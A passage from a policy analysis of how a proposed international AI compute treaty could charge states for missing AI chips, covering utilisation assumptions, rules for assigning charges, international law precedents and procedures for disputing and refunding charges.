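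Utilisation is much more open to dispute. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about 50 per cent, not counting repeated operations. For State A, the charge would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 1 per cent utilisation and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 90 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the 20,000 missing chips could perform six times as many operations in a year as MIRI's draft would allow in a training run, so the utilisation figure hardly affects whether hiding them is a concern.

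State A would argue for the utilisation of an average owner, which may be very low. Its rivals would care about the utilisation a competent violator could achieve. Forty per cent is a reasonable compromise, since chips scattered among hidden sites would probably work together less efficiently than chips in a purpose-built data centre. Assuming full utilisation would be simpler, but no real project achieves it, and State A could fairly complain that it was being charged for computation the chips could not have done.

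### The continuous-use presumption

Utilisation is separate from idle time. A chip can run all day at 40 per cent of its peak because it spends much of the day waiting for data. The continuous-use presumption assumes only that the chip has no idle hours.

That is fairly accurate for chips in a commercial data centre. With the 7 per cent idle share in Dean and Larsen's example, the presumption would overstate working hours by about 8 per cent. Buyers acquire this hardware to run it and sell the hours, not to hold it, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a note on the finances of the cloud company CoreWeave.

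The presumption leads to overcharging when chips are sitting in a warehouse. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong stayed there for a year without an inspection, the charge at 40 per cent utilisation would be about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 30 times State A's, even though the chips had not been used. A single visit could prevent this if the owner let the inspectors in.

Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. The continuous-use presumption is harsher in that it also applies to a government that cooperates fully and still can't find the chips, but milder in that it assigns an amount of compute without accusing the government of anything.

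### When the clock starts

For a missing chip that inspectors have already seen, the charge runs from their last check. If they check every six months, the chip could have disappeared at any time between the two visits, but the formula assumes it disappeared right after the first. If every date is equally likely, this overcharges the state by about three months on average, which for State A would come to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. More frequent checks would shrink this error.

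An owner's report should not restart the count of how long chips have been unaccounted for. US export rules already require certain approved data centres abroad to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald, but those reports show only where the owner says the chips are.

Even inspectors who visit a site can be misled. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro staged replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already on their way to China. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering. If inspectors later learn that they counted replicas, the verifier should backdate the charge to the last genuine check.

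Chips that no inspector has ever seen have no last verification date, so the parties must agree on when the charge starts. The date of sale would be the strictest choice. If dealers had sold State A's missing chips two years before the agreement took effect, the first annual charge would cover three years and reach 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Most of that would be for computing that no agreement restricted at the time.

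Counting from the day the agreement takes effect is easier to defend. Counting only from the end of the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for gathering chips would cut State A's first-year charge by a third, to about 1.7 × 10²⁶, but it would leave any computing done during those days uncharged. A better arrangement would charge only for chips still missing at the deadline and date those charges from the day the agreement took effect. Honest owners would still have 120 days to gather their chips, and nobody would gain by running hidden chips in the meantime.

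### Broken and ageing chips

Without an allowance for breakage, the verifier would charge State A for 20,000 working chips every year. If 2 per cent failed each year, as in the earlier illustration, about 19,600 would still work after one year and 17,700 after six, so the overcharge would start small and grow. The verifier could measure each chip model's failure rate at declared sites and apply it to the missing chips. State A would probably argue for a higher rate because hidden chips, it would say, get worse maintenance.

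Financial depreciation is much faster. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave's lenders write chips down to zero in equal steps over six years. On that schedule, State A's charge would halve after three years and fall to zero after six. But a working six-year-old chip has lost market value because newer chips are better, and it still performs as many operations per second as it did when new.

Better algorithms also make old chips more dangerous. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 20,000 chips can do in the second year what would have taken 60,000 in the first. A discount for age would therefore lower the charge as the danger grew. The formula should deduct chips that have probably failed, but not those that are merely old.

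### Charging operations or chips

The parties could avoid the arguments about utilisation and dates by charging for capacity instead. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the compute that hardware performs over a period from the capacity it has at a given moment. On a capacity basis, State A's charge would be 20,000 H100-equivalents for as long as the chips were missing.

A capacity charge does not depend on how long the chips have been missing. If State A lost track of its 20,000 chips last month and another country lost track of the same number five years ago, both would receive the same charge, although the second country's chips could have performed 60 times as much computation. A charge in FLOP reflects that difference.

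But a total in FLOP is easy to misread, because MIRI's draft limits each training run, not a country's total. State A's 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be one run, or more than 25,000 runs that each stay below 10²² FLOP and need no approval. The total also doesn't show whether the chips were connected, which matters because 20,000 chips in separate locations could not train what 20,000 in one building could. The United Nations lists memory and the links between devices, alongside operations per second, among the things a verifier can measure.

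Capacity better measures what State A might do next, while FLOP better measures what it might already have done. The ledger can record both, as long as the parties deduct only one of them from the same allowance.

### Unexplained compute at declared sites

A state can also do forbidden work on chips whose location is known. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore separates two checks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the declared split and that no other compute exists. The charge for missing chips addresses the second check, while compute accounting, which subtracts the declared uses from the total, addresses the first.

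One method from Baker and colleagues converts the declared work into chip-hours:

*chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)*

Suppose State A also has 300,000 H100-equivalents at declared sites and they run all year, for a total of 2.63 billion chip-hours. Its operators declare jobs totalling 4.45 × 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors confirm them by re-running samples on computers that both sides trust. At 50 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the declared jobs account for about 2.47 billion chip-hours. The remaining 160 million or so, about 6 per cent, are equivalent to 18,000 chips running all year.

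This result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the operators declared everything but their chips ran at only 40 per cent, the verifier, still assuming 50 per cent, would find a fifth of the chip-hours unexplained, as though 60,000 chips had been doing secret work. Assuming too low a utilisation could leave real undeclared work unnoticed. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers use the best utilisation achievable in practice, not a large overestimate, and help honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

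The companies' own records are a good starting point. Leading AI companies probably already track their compute carefully to control costs and plan new infrastructure, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). Outsiders could compare those records with other evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that verifiers record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, which the operator would later have to match to its declared jobs. Power metering alone leaves an uncertain amount of compute unaccounted for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines electrical readings as a check on what operators declare.

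Dean and Larsen think that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic logging procedure, but that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. Their figure covers errors in companies' disclosures, which include jobs filed under the wrong purpose as well as hidden jobs, so the share of compute that is not reported at all may be smaller.

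Still, for State A, 6 per cent amounts to 18,000 chips' worth of work, almost as much as its 20,000 missing chips could do. Six per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 1.2 million, slightly more than the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for. An agreement that charged for every missing chip but ignored the declared sites could leave half of the covert compute uncharged.

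Charging for the whole 6 per cent would be unfair, though, because it would penalise states for the auditors' imprecision, and the states that declared the most chips would be charged the most. The parties could instead agree on a margin of error and charge only for unexplained chip-hours beyond it. Inspectors can also visit declared sites and ask what the machines were doing, which they can't do for missing chips.

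The verifier would need to record the two amounts separately but judge them together. Baker and colleagues warn that a small violation at known sites and another at hidden ones could add up to a large one, and they suggest setting the threshold for each at, for example, half of the overall limit. The verifier must also avoid counting the same hours twice. If a chip disappears from a declared site in June, its hours up to the last check belong in the site's accounts, and only later hours count toward the charge for missing chips.

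## Deciding which state bears the charge

A missing chip has no known location, so the parties have to presume one before they can charge anybody. The chip balance only narrows the question. If Malaysia's records show 1,000 more chips than inspectors can find there, those chips may be in a Malaysian warehouse or in another country altogether. No draft agreement has a rule for this, but there are four obvious candidates:

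- **Custody rule:** the charge goes to the state where a verifier last confirmed the chip.
- **Evidence rule:** the charge goes to the state where the chip probably is now.
- **Operator rule:** the charge goes to the home state of the company that owns or runs the chip.
- **Pooling rule:** all parties share the charge.

### A server in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had a system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the US restricts for export to China. Reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, traced them to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Gigabyte has not named the customer and does not know how the system reached Shanghai. Two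 Chinese firms installed the chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

A Blackwell chip of this kind is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the system is equivalent to roughly 170 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation the charge would be about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, twice the level at which MIRI's draft bans a training run.

Suppose that a compute agreement had been in force, and that inspectors had confirmed the system in Taiwan and again at the Malaysian buyer's premises before it disappeared. The four rules would give different answers:

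| Rule | Who bears the charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Malaysia | Inspectors last saw the system there |
| Evidence | China | The serial numbers appear in documents about a Shanghai site |
| Operator | Malaysia, China or another state | It depends on which company counts as the owner or operator |
| Pooling | Every party | Each takes a share under an agreed formula |

### The last confirmed location

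The custody rule has a close nuclear precedent. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, an exporting state is responsible for a shipment of nuclear material until the importing state takes over, no later than when the material arrives. A state does not become responsible merely because the shipment crosses its territory. Malaysia couldn't use that exemption because it was the declared destination. If the system had gone straight from Taiwan to Shanghai on false papers, no inspector would have confirmed its arrival in Malaysia, and the charge would have stayed with Taiwan.

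MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would produce the records needed to apply this rule. Article V requires the coalition's technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving parties coordinate with that body on routing, custody and receipt.

The custody rule requires no intelligence reports and is easy to apply, since every inspected chip has exactly one last confirmed location. In the Gigabyte case, though, it would wrongly charge Malaysia, rather than China, for a computer Malaysia no longer had.

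Smugglers could even choose which country bears the charge. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route in the Supermicro case. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia. That company had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, while false documents named the company as the end user. The defendants are presumed innocent, but a scheme like this would leave official records placing the servers in whichever country the smugglers picked for their front company.

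The rule also doesn't cover chips that no inspector has seen, which is nearly all of them at the start of an agreement. For these chips, the verifier would have to use the last country where customs or sales records place them. Those records often don't trace chips to their real user, so the presumption would be weaker.

### Where the evidence points

If the documents in the Gigabyte case are genuine, the evidence rule charges the right country. The documents are unusually good evidence because they tie particular serial numbers to a particular site. A verifier could ask to inspect that site, and any chips found there would no longer be missing. The rule matters more when the evidence identifies a country but not a site. That evidence is more typically a gap in trade statistics or an informant's tip, which is much easier to dispute.

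The parties would also have to decide how to assign the charge when the verifier has only probabilities for where a system is. Suppose 100 such systems vanish from Malaysia, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being in China and a 40 per cent chance of still being in Malaysia. If the verifier always charges the likelier state, it charges China for all 100, though about 40 are probably in Malaysia. If it splits each charge in proportion to the odds, it charges China for 60 and Malaysia for 40, which is right on average. Splitting the charge for any one server is odd, but the ledger's purpose is to get the totals right.

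A more serious problem is who supplies the evidence. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China each run their own verification alongside the coalition's. Each would therefore often be the main source of evidence against the other, and neither would want to reveal how it obtained that evidence.

### The company's home state

Owners and operators control the hardware, keep the records and can switch the machines off. The operator rule is attractive because their home governments can pressure them even when the machines are abroad.

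In the Gigabyte case, however, the rule does not identify a single state. The buyer was in Malaysia, but if it were a subsidiary of a Singaporean company, Singapore would bear the charge based on ownership. If "operator" means whoever installed and ran the chips, China bears it. A smuggler can also quickly complicate ownership by adding another shell company.

Even legitimate data centres are hard to match with an operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public data up to the third quarter of 2024. It could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 36 per cent of the investment. A verifier with legal powers would identify more operators, but the owners of covert data centres would be trying to avoid identification.

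The operator rule would also shift much of the burden to the United States. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that the country hosts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity, and they found that American companies operate 48 per cent of the projects elsewhere, weighted by investment. If chips went missing at the same rate everywhere, the United States would bear about 54 per cent of the charges under a territorial rule and about 76 per cent under an operator rule. The second figure is rough, because it treats investment as a measure of capacity and includes planned projects, but the direction is clear enough to predict that American negotiators would oppose the operator rule.

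### A share for everyone

Under the pooling rule, the parties share the charge, so nobody needs to know where a chip went. They could split it equally or in proportion to their declared compute. Under the proportional split, the United States would bear more than half of the charge for the system in Shanghai, although its export controls were meant to keep such systems out of China. The rule would also be a poor deterrent, because a state that hid chips would bear only its usual share of the charge for them.

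Pooling does suit one kind of gap, where the world balance shows missing chips that no national balance explains, perhaps because the production figure is wrong. In that case, no state is more suspect than another and the chips may not exist, so charging every state a little is fairer than charging one state for the whole gap.

### Combining the rules

No single rule is good enough, and the most defensible arrangement is probably to apply several in order. The charge first goes to the state that last had verified custody of the chip or, if nobody ever inspected the chip, to the last state in its records. It moves to another state if there is good evidence for doing so. Any compute that still has no plausible host is charged to the pool. The operator's home state is not charged for that role, but it has a duty to make the company hand over its records.

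In the Gigabyte case, the verifier would first charge Malaysia. If the evidence showed that the system had reached Shanghai by March 2026, the verifier would transfer the charge for March onwards to China and leave Malaysia with the charge for earlier months, without changing the total.

Agreeing on any such sequence will be difficult, because each rule favours some states over others. Friedman objects to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* on the grounds that a common danger does not resolve disagreements over relative power. Climate negotiators have had the same problem with emissions from fuel for international ships and aircraft. In the 1990s they considered assigning the emissions to the country that sold the fuel, to the home state of the carrier, to the country of departure or arrival, or to all parties in proportion to their national emissions.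 They never agreed, so governments report these emissions separately and leave them out of their national totals. A compute agreement that postponed the question could similarly end up with a separate list of chips charged to no state.

### What general international law requires

Unless the treaty expressly settled the matter, a charged government would ask what it had done wrong. The usual test comes from the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts widely rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Under Articles 4 to 11, that conduct is mainly the conduct of officials, bodies exercising public authority, and people acting on the state's instructions or under its control. A reseller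 who ships a server to Shanghai for profit is none of these, so the smuggling is not Malaysia's act. Malaysian officials' failure to stop it could be a wrongful act, but only if Malaysia owed other states a duty to act.

International law gives states duties over what happens on their territory. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. Albania had watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and it had warned no one. The court held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

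The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle for the charge. The court added that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that the state knew of an unlawful act there, make it responsible, or shift the burden of proof. The four-step rule charges a state because chips are presumed to be on its soil, which is almost exactly what the court declined to do. The judgment supports the evidence rule better, because the court allowed an injured state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when it can't search its neighbour's territory.

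The other case, *Trail Smelter*, concerned a privately owned metal works in British Columbia whose fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct, on the principle that a state may not permit its territory to be used in a way that causes such injury in another state. The tribunal limited this duty to cases of serious consequence and required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Farmers could point to their damaged fields, but no one can show that a missing server has injured anybody. Canada had also agreed in a 1935 convention to submit the dispute to the tribunal, so even this leading case on territorial responsibility depended on consent.

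### Reasonable effort is not enough

Lawyers describe most duties of this kind as duties of due diligence, meaning that the state must make a reasonable effort to prevent harm but need not succeed. *From Compute to Coercion*, an academic paper on AI-enabled influence and cyber operations, proposes that states meet this duty for computing by regulating cloud companies, for example by requiring them to identify customers, keep records and suspend access in defined cases. The demands would rise with the likely harm, knowledge of the risk and the means available.

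Malaysia could make a decent case under that standard. Its customs service has seized $12 million worth of AI chips hidden in 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. It is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported imported AI hardware. Singapore has charged another executive over questionable purchases of 917 servers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A tribunal might still find the controls too slow or too weak, but it would be judging the government's effort, and that effort does not change the number of operations the chips in Shanghai perform.

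Even wording that sounds like a guarantee may not escape this standard. Under MIRI's draft, each party "ensures" that large chip clusters within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted a similar phrase, a state's "responsibility to ensure" that mining companies it sponsors obey the rules, as a duty to use adequate means and make the best possible effort. A company's violation did not automatically make the sponsoring state liable. A party to MIRI's draft that had searched hard but missed 20,000 chips could cite that opinion in its defence.

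### Absolute liability in space law

States can agree to stricter terms, as they did most clearly in the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects. Under Article II, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The victim must show that the object caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. This strict liability has very few defences. Under Article VI, the launching state may escape liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence.

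The convention also covers cases where several states could be liable. A launching state may be one that launches the object, procures the launch, or has its territory or facility used for it. When two or more states launch an object together, each is liable for the whole damage, and one that pays can seek a contribution from the others. A compute treaty could borrow this right of contribution. Malaysia, for example, might first bear the charge for the Gigabyte system and then recover it from whichever state turned out to have the chips.

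The proposed charge goes further than space law in two respects, though. First, the convention applies only after damage to people or property, while the charge would arise before any harm. Second, Article III makes liability depend on fault when one space object damages another in orbit. Governments accepted absolute liability for damage on the ground because the victims had taken no part in the risk and could hardly prove what had gone wrong inside a foreign satellite. Parties to a compute agreement would be in a similar position because they can't see inside a hidden data centre. That is a good argument for writing a strict rule into the treaty, but it doesn't create one if the treaty has none.

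The charge therefore needs states' express consent. The treaty would have to say that missing chips lead to a charge even if the state was not at fault, and set out the presumption about location, the formula for the amount and the order in which the assignment rules apply. If the treaty contained only a general promise to control AI hardware, every charged state could argue that it had done its best.

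### An entry instead of a verdict

The drafters could make the rule strict either by treating any missing chip as a breach of the treaty or by treating the charge as an adjustment to the state's account that implies no breach. Under the 2001 articles, a state in breach must make reparation, and injured states may be entitled to take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps meant to make it comply. A government that had honestly lost track of some chips would resist being held in breach and would probably dispute every count.

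An accounting entry is easier for a state to accept than an accusation of lying. Similarly, under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, expert reviewers could replace a developed country's emissions figures with an adjusted estimate if the figures were incomplete or did not follow the agreed methods. The estimate was conservative so that countries would not benefit from poor data. Reviewers could therefore correct a number without finding that the government had lied.

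The one well-known claim under the space convention suggests the same preference. In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million to settle the claim without admitting liability, even though a rule of absolute liability was in force.

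This approach gives states a weaker legal position against real cheats. Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that if the law does not clearly make an intrusion into an AI system unlawful, the victim has no basis for countermeasures and must rely mainly on retorsion, which covers lawful but unfriendly steps such as sanctions or the expulsion of diplomats. Similarly, a state that wanted to retaliate over a ledger entry could use whatever remedies the treaty attached to the charge, but the entry would not entitle it to anything more.

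Kurosaki also notes that when allies impose sanctions under their own domestic laws, no single measure amounts to a joint finding of illegality. A ledger would at least give the parties a joint finding about the number of missing chips. If inspectors later proved that officials had hidden the chips, the parties could bring a separate claim for breach. In the meantime, the entry would stand, because correcting the ledger wouldn't require proof of a crime.

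### Foreign operators and remote customers

MIRI's draft gives each party duties over chips "within their jurisdiction", but this phrase is imprecise. Richardson and colleagues explain that a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals and companies abroad. An American-run data centre in Malaysia may therefore fall under both governments. Each might assume the other was responsible for declaring it, or both might declare the same chips.

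Territory is the better test for assigning the charge itself. Inspectors need the territorial government's permission to enter, and that government can search the building, inspect the power supply and stop trucks at the border. Foreign military bases and embassies are an exception, because the local authorities cannot enter them freely. If evidence places missing chips inside one, the state that runs the premises should bear the charge.

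Remote customers raise a different question, since a company in one country can rent chips in another. US export policy has recently put more weight on the customer's nationality. Rhodium Group describes the withdrawn January 2025 rule as limiting chips mainly by destination. The Commerce Department's new rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying users whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026)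 says the rule is meant to stop customers getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

That test makes sense for a known data centre with a list of customers, but it is of little use for missing chips, since a verifier that can't find the machine is unlikely to know who is using it. If the chips are in Malaysia and a Chinese company uses them remotely, the charge should stay with Malaysia, because it is still the state that can send someone to unplug them. A treaty could separately count rented compute at declared sites against the customer's home state, as long as it did not also count the same hours against the host.

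### Non-parties and territory without a government

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not agreed to them, so a non-party has no obligations under the ledger. MIRI's draft would deny non-parties access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, but some chips will already be there and smugglers will bring in others. Under the custody rule, the charge for a smuggled chip stays with the last party that had it. This is hard on a country whose exporters were deceived, but otherwise any chip moved into a non-party would drop out of the accounts, and smugglers would soon exploit this.

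Taiwan needs its own arrangement. Most advanced AI chips are made there, so under a custody rule it would often be the first place recorded. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest something similar for chips. The ledger would also need an account for Taiwan that neither Beijing nor Taipei could read as a ruling on its political status, which would be harder to arrange than inspections.

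Some governments do not control all of their territory. In its 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was occupying illegally, the International Court of Justice based a state's liability for acts affecting other states on physical control, whether or not the state had lawful title. By that logic, an occupying power should bear the charge for chips in the area it occupies. Where rebels hold the ground and no foreign state controls them, there may be no suitable state to charge. The court considered a similar case in 2005, when Uganda complained that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels on its territory. The court did not accept that Zaire's failure to stop them in a remote border region amounted to toleration. Charges for areas like this could go into the pool until a government regains control. A war zone is unlikely to have a large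 data centre, but someone could plausibly run 100 H100-equivalents there in a container with a generator.

### States too poor to search

A strict charge is hardest on states with small allowances and weak customs services. Suppose a country may use 5,000 H100-equivalents and smugglers route 2,000 through a front company in its capital. If the verifier deducts the charge from the allowance, the country loses 40 per cent of its legal compute because of chips that may have been there for only a week. The same deduction would be a tiny share of the United States' allowance.

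Lower standards for poor countries would give chip smugglers a reason to operate there. The seabed chamber considered a similar problem in 2011. It held that developing and developed states generally have the same duties when they sponsor mining companies, because otherwise companies would set up in whichever countries had the lightest obligations. However, the chamber accepted that what a state must do to meet a given duty can depend on its capabilities, and it stressed that developing states should receive help.

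A compute agreement could apply the same formula everywhere and pay for the searches that poor countries cannot afford. MIRI's draft already has a source of money, because members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, fund the coalition's regular budget. A poor state could ask the verifier to search on its behalf, and the parties could suspend the deduction during the search. The entry would stay in the ledger, so the chips would still count toward the world total. If the state refused to let the searchers in, the deduction would resume.

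## Contesting and clearing a charge

A charge rests on the claims that the missing chips exist, are on the state's territory, and have been running. The state can dispute any of these claims, but each needs different evidence.

No draft agreement has a procedure for this. The nearest model is Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which deals with suspected violations. A party with a concern notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, takes over. Five days may be enough to explain one suspicious building, but not to trace 20,000 chips through a chain of resellers. A ledger would need a slower procedure, perhaps like this:

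1. The verifier makes a provisional entry and records the chip count, speed, utilisation and dates behind it.
2. It sends the state the whole calculation, with serial numbers where it has them, and the state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours.
3. The state has 90 days to submit evidence.
4. A panel rules within another 30 days, taking each batch of chips separately.
5. The verifier corrects the ledger but leaves the old figure visible. Either side can reopen the case if new evidence turns up.

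The charge keeps growing during the dispute, so the state gains nothing by stalling.

### State A finds 12,000 chips

After a year, State A has been charged about 252 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its 20,000 missing H100-equivalents, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. The verifier sends notice, and State A's customs officers and police start searching for the chips. By the time the panel rules four months later, the charge has reached 336 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the searchers have found 12,000 of the chips, 7,000 in sealed crates in a customs warehouse and 5,000 in the racks of a bankrupt cloud company.

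State A is no longer charged for the chips once they are found, provided they go to a declared site. Its annual charge falls from 252 × 10²⁴ to 101 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which covers the 8,000 chips still missing. It is harder to decide what to do about the 16 months of charges already on the ledger.

An automatic refund would be a mistake. State A could run 12,000 chips in secret for 16 months, performing 202 times the computation at which MIRI's draft bans a training run, then "find" them and wipe the record clean. But refusing all refunds would leave the ledger claiming that chips in sealed crates had done calculations they could not have done. The best rule is to refund only the time for which the state can prove that the chips were idle. Under that rule the panel would decide as follows:

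| Batch | Chips | Charged so far (10²⁴ FLOP) | Refund | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed crates | 7,000 | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| Bankrupt company's racks | 5,000 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Still missing | 8,000 | 134 | 0 | 134 |
| Total | 20,000 | 336 | 118 | 218 |

The host state gets a refund for the crated chips because several pieces of evidence together suggest they were not used. Customs papers show that they arrived before the agreement took effect, and the manufacturer's seals are intact. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a warehouse with a 100-kilowatt connection could have run no more than about 140 of them at once. The limited power supply alone would not be enough, since someone could have used the chips elsewhere and brought them to the warehouse last week.

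The 5,000 chips in the racks were plugged in, and nobody logged what they ran. They may have run chatbots for paying customers or sat idle, but State A can't show which, so the charge stays. If the power company could prove it cut off the site on a certain date, State A would get a refund from that date.

Proving that chips were idle is much easier if monitoring is set up in advance. Article VII of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, requires owners to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't determine. Inspectors or approved devices then continually verify that the chips stay off. State A could store its recovered chips this way and incur no charge for them, but this wouldn't show whether they were idle during the 16 months before the inspectors came.

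### Evidence that could clear the rest

The simplest way to clear a chip is to present it for inspection. Inspectors read the serial number, test the hardware and take the chip off the missing list. The state can bring the chip to a declared site and keep the original building closed, which matters if that building is on a military base. Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that access that reassures a rival can also show it what to attack in a war. Under the refund rule, the state could keep the building secret, but it would probably have to accept the charge for the past, because chips brought to another site carry no proof of where they have been.

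A charge is harder to clear when the chips have been destroyed. Scher and colleagues would forbid parties to destroy AI chips without oversight, and Iraq's experience after the 1991 Gulf War shows why. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles under international supervision. Iraq secretly destroyed many of them itself that summer and kept poor records. UN inspectors later dug up missile remains, compared them with Soviet delivery records, and accounted for all but two of 819 imported missiles. They could not account for chemical and biological agents that Iraq said it had poured away. Suspicion about those agents helped to justify the invasion of 2003, after which American-led investigators found no stockpiles.

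Chips resemble the missiles more than the chemicals, since they have serial numbers and leave solid remains. State A could clear a burnt-out chip by producing the board. But to get a refund, it would also have to show when the chip failed, perhaps with a dated repair ticket, because a chip that failed yesterday may have worked for the previous 16 months.

Corrected sales records can show that a chip never reached State A. If a distributor proves that 3,000 of the 8,000 missing chips went to State B instead, the panel should cancel State A's whole charge for them, about 50 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the chips still exist, so the verifier should open an entry for State B in the same ruling. This gives State B a strong reason to check the distributor's claim, which makes the correction more trustworthy than one that only deletes chips. If the seller claims that the chips never existed, the verifier has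 to check the factory's records, because a company's word is not enough. The United Nations likewise says that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight.

Challenge inspections can establish what is inside one building. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the host state must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. A crew could empty a small site in that time, so the draft lets officials watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. It also limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one party's territory. State A's last 8,000 chips would fit into 80 containers of 100 each, and the verifier would need four years to inspect them all, even if it knew every address. Finding a building empty would clear only that building, and State A would still have to account for the chips.

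Whistleblowers can reveal what satellites miss, and Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful to foreign verifiers for clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Their draft agreement bans retaliation, voids secrecy clauses in contracts, and requires parties to offer informants and their families asylum. These protections also make testimony in the host state's favour more credible. A technician who says that the missing chips burned in a warehouse fire is easier to believe if she could have contradicted that account and left the country safely.

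A panel should treat an informant's account as a reason to inspect, and change the balance only when inspectors find evidence that supports it. Informants on Iraq's weapons programs were not equally reliable. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, which was largely true. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, described mobile germ-weapons laboratories, which American officials cited in the case for war, but he later admitted that he had made them up.

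### The burden of proof

No state can prove that it is hiding nothing, though South Africa came about as close as any government has. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and it gave the IAEA its production records and wide access to its sites. The agency found no sign that South Africa had left anything out of its declared inventory, but this did not prove that the inventory was complete.

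With the ledger, State A has to account for 20,000 particular chips, many with known serial numbers, which is a smaller task than showing that no secret data centre exists anywhere on its territory. Before the burden passes to State A, the verifier should have to prove the count using factory and sales records that State A can examine. This division is fair because each side has to prove what it is best placed to know.

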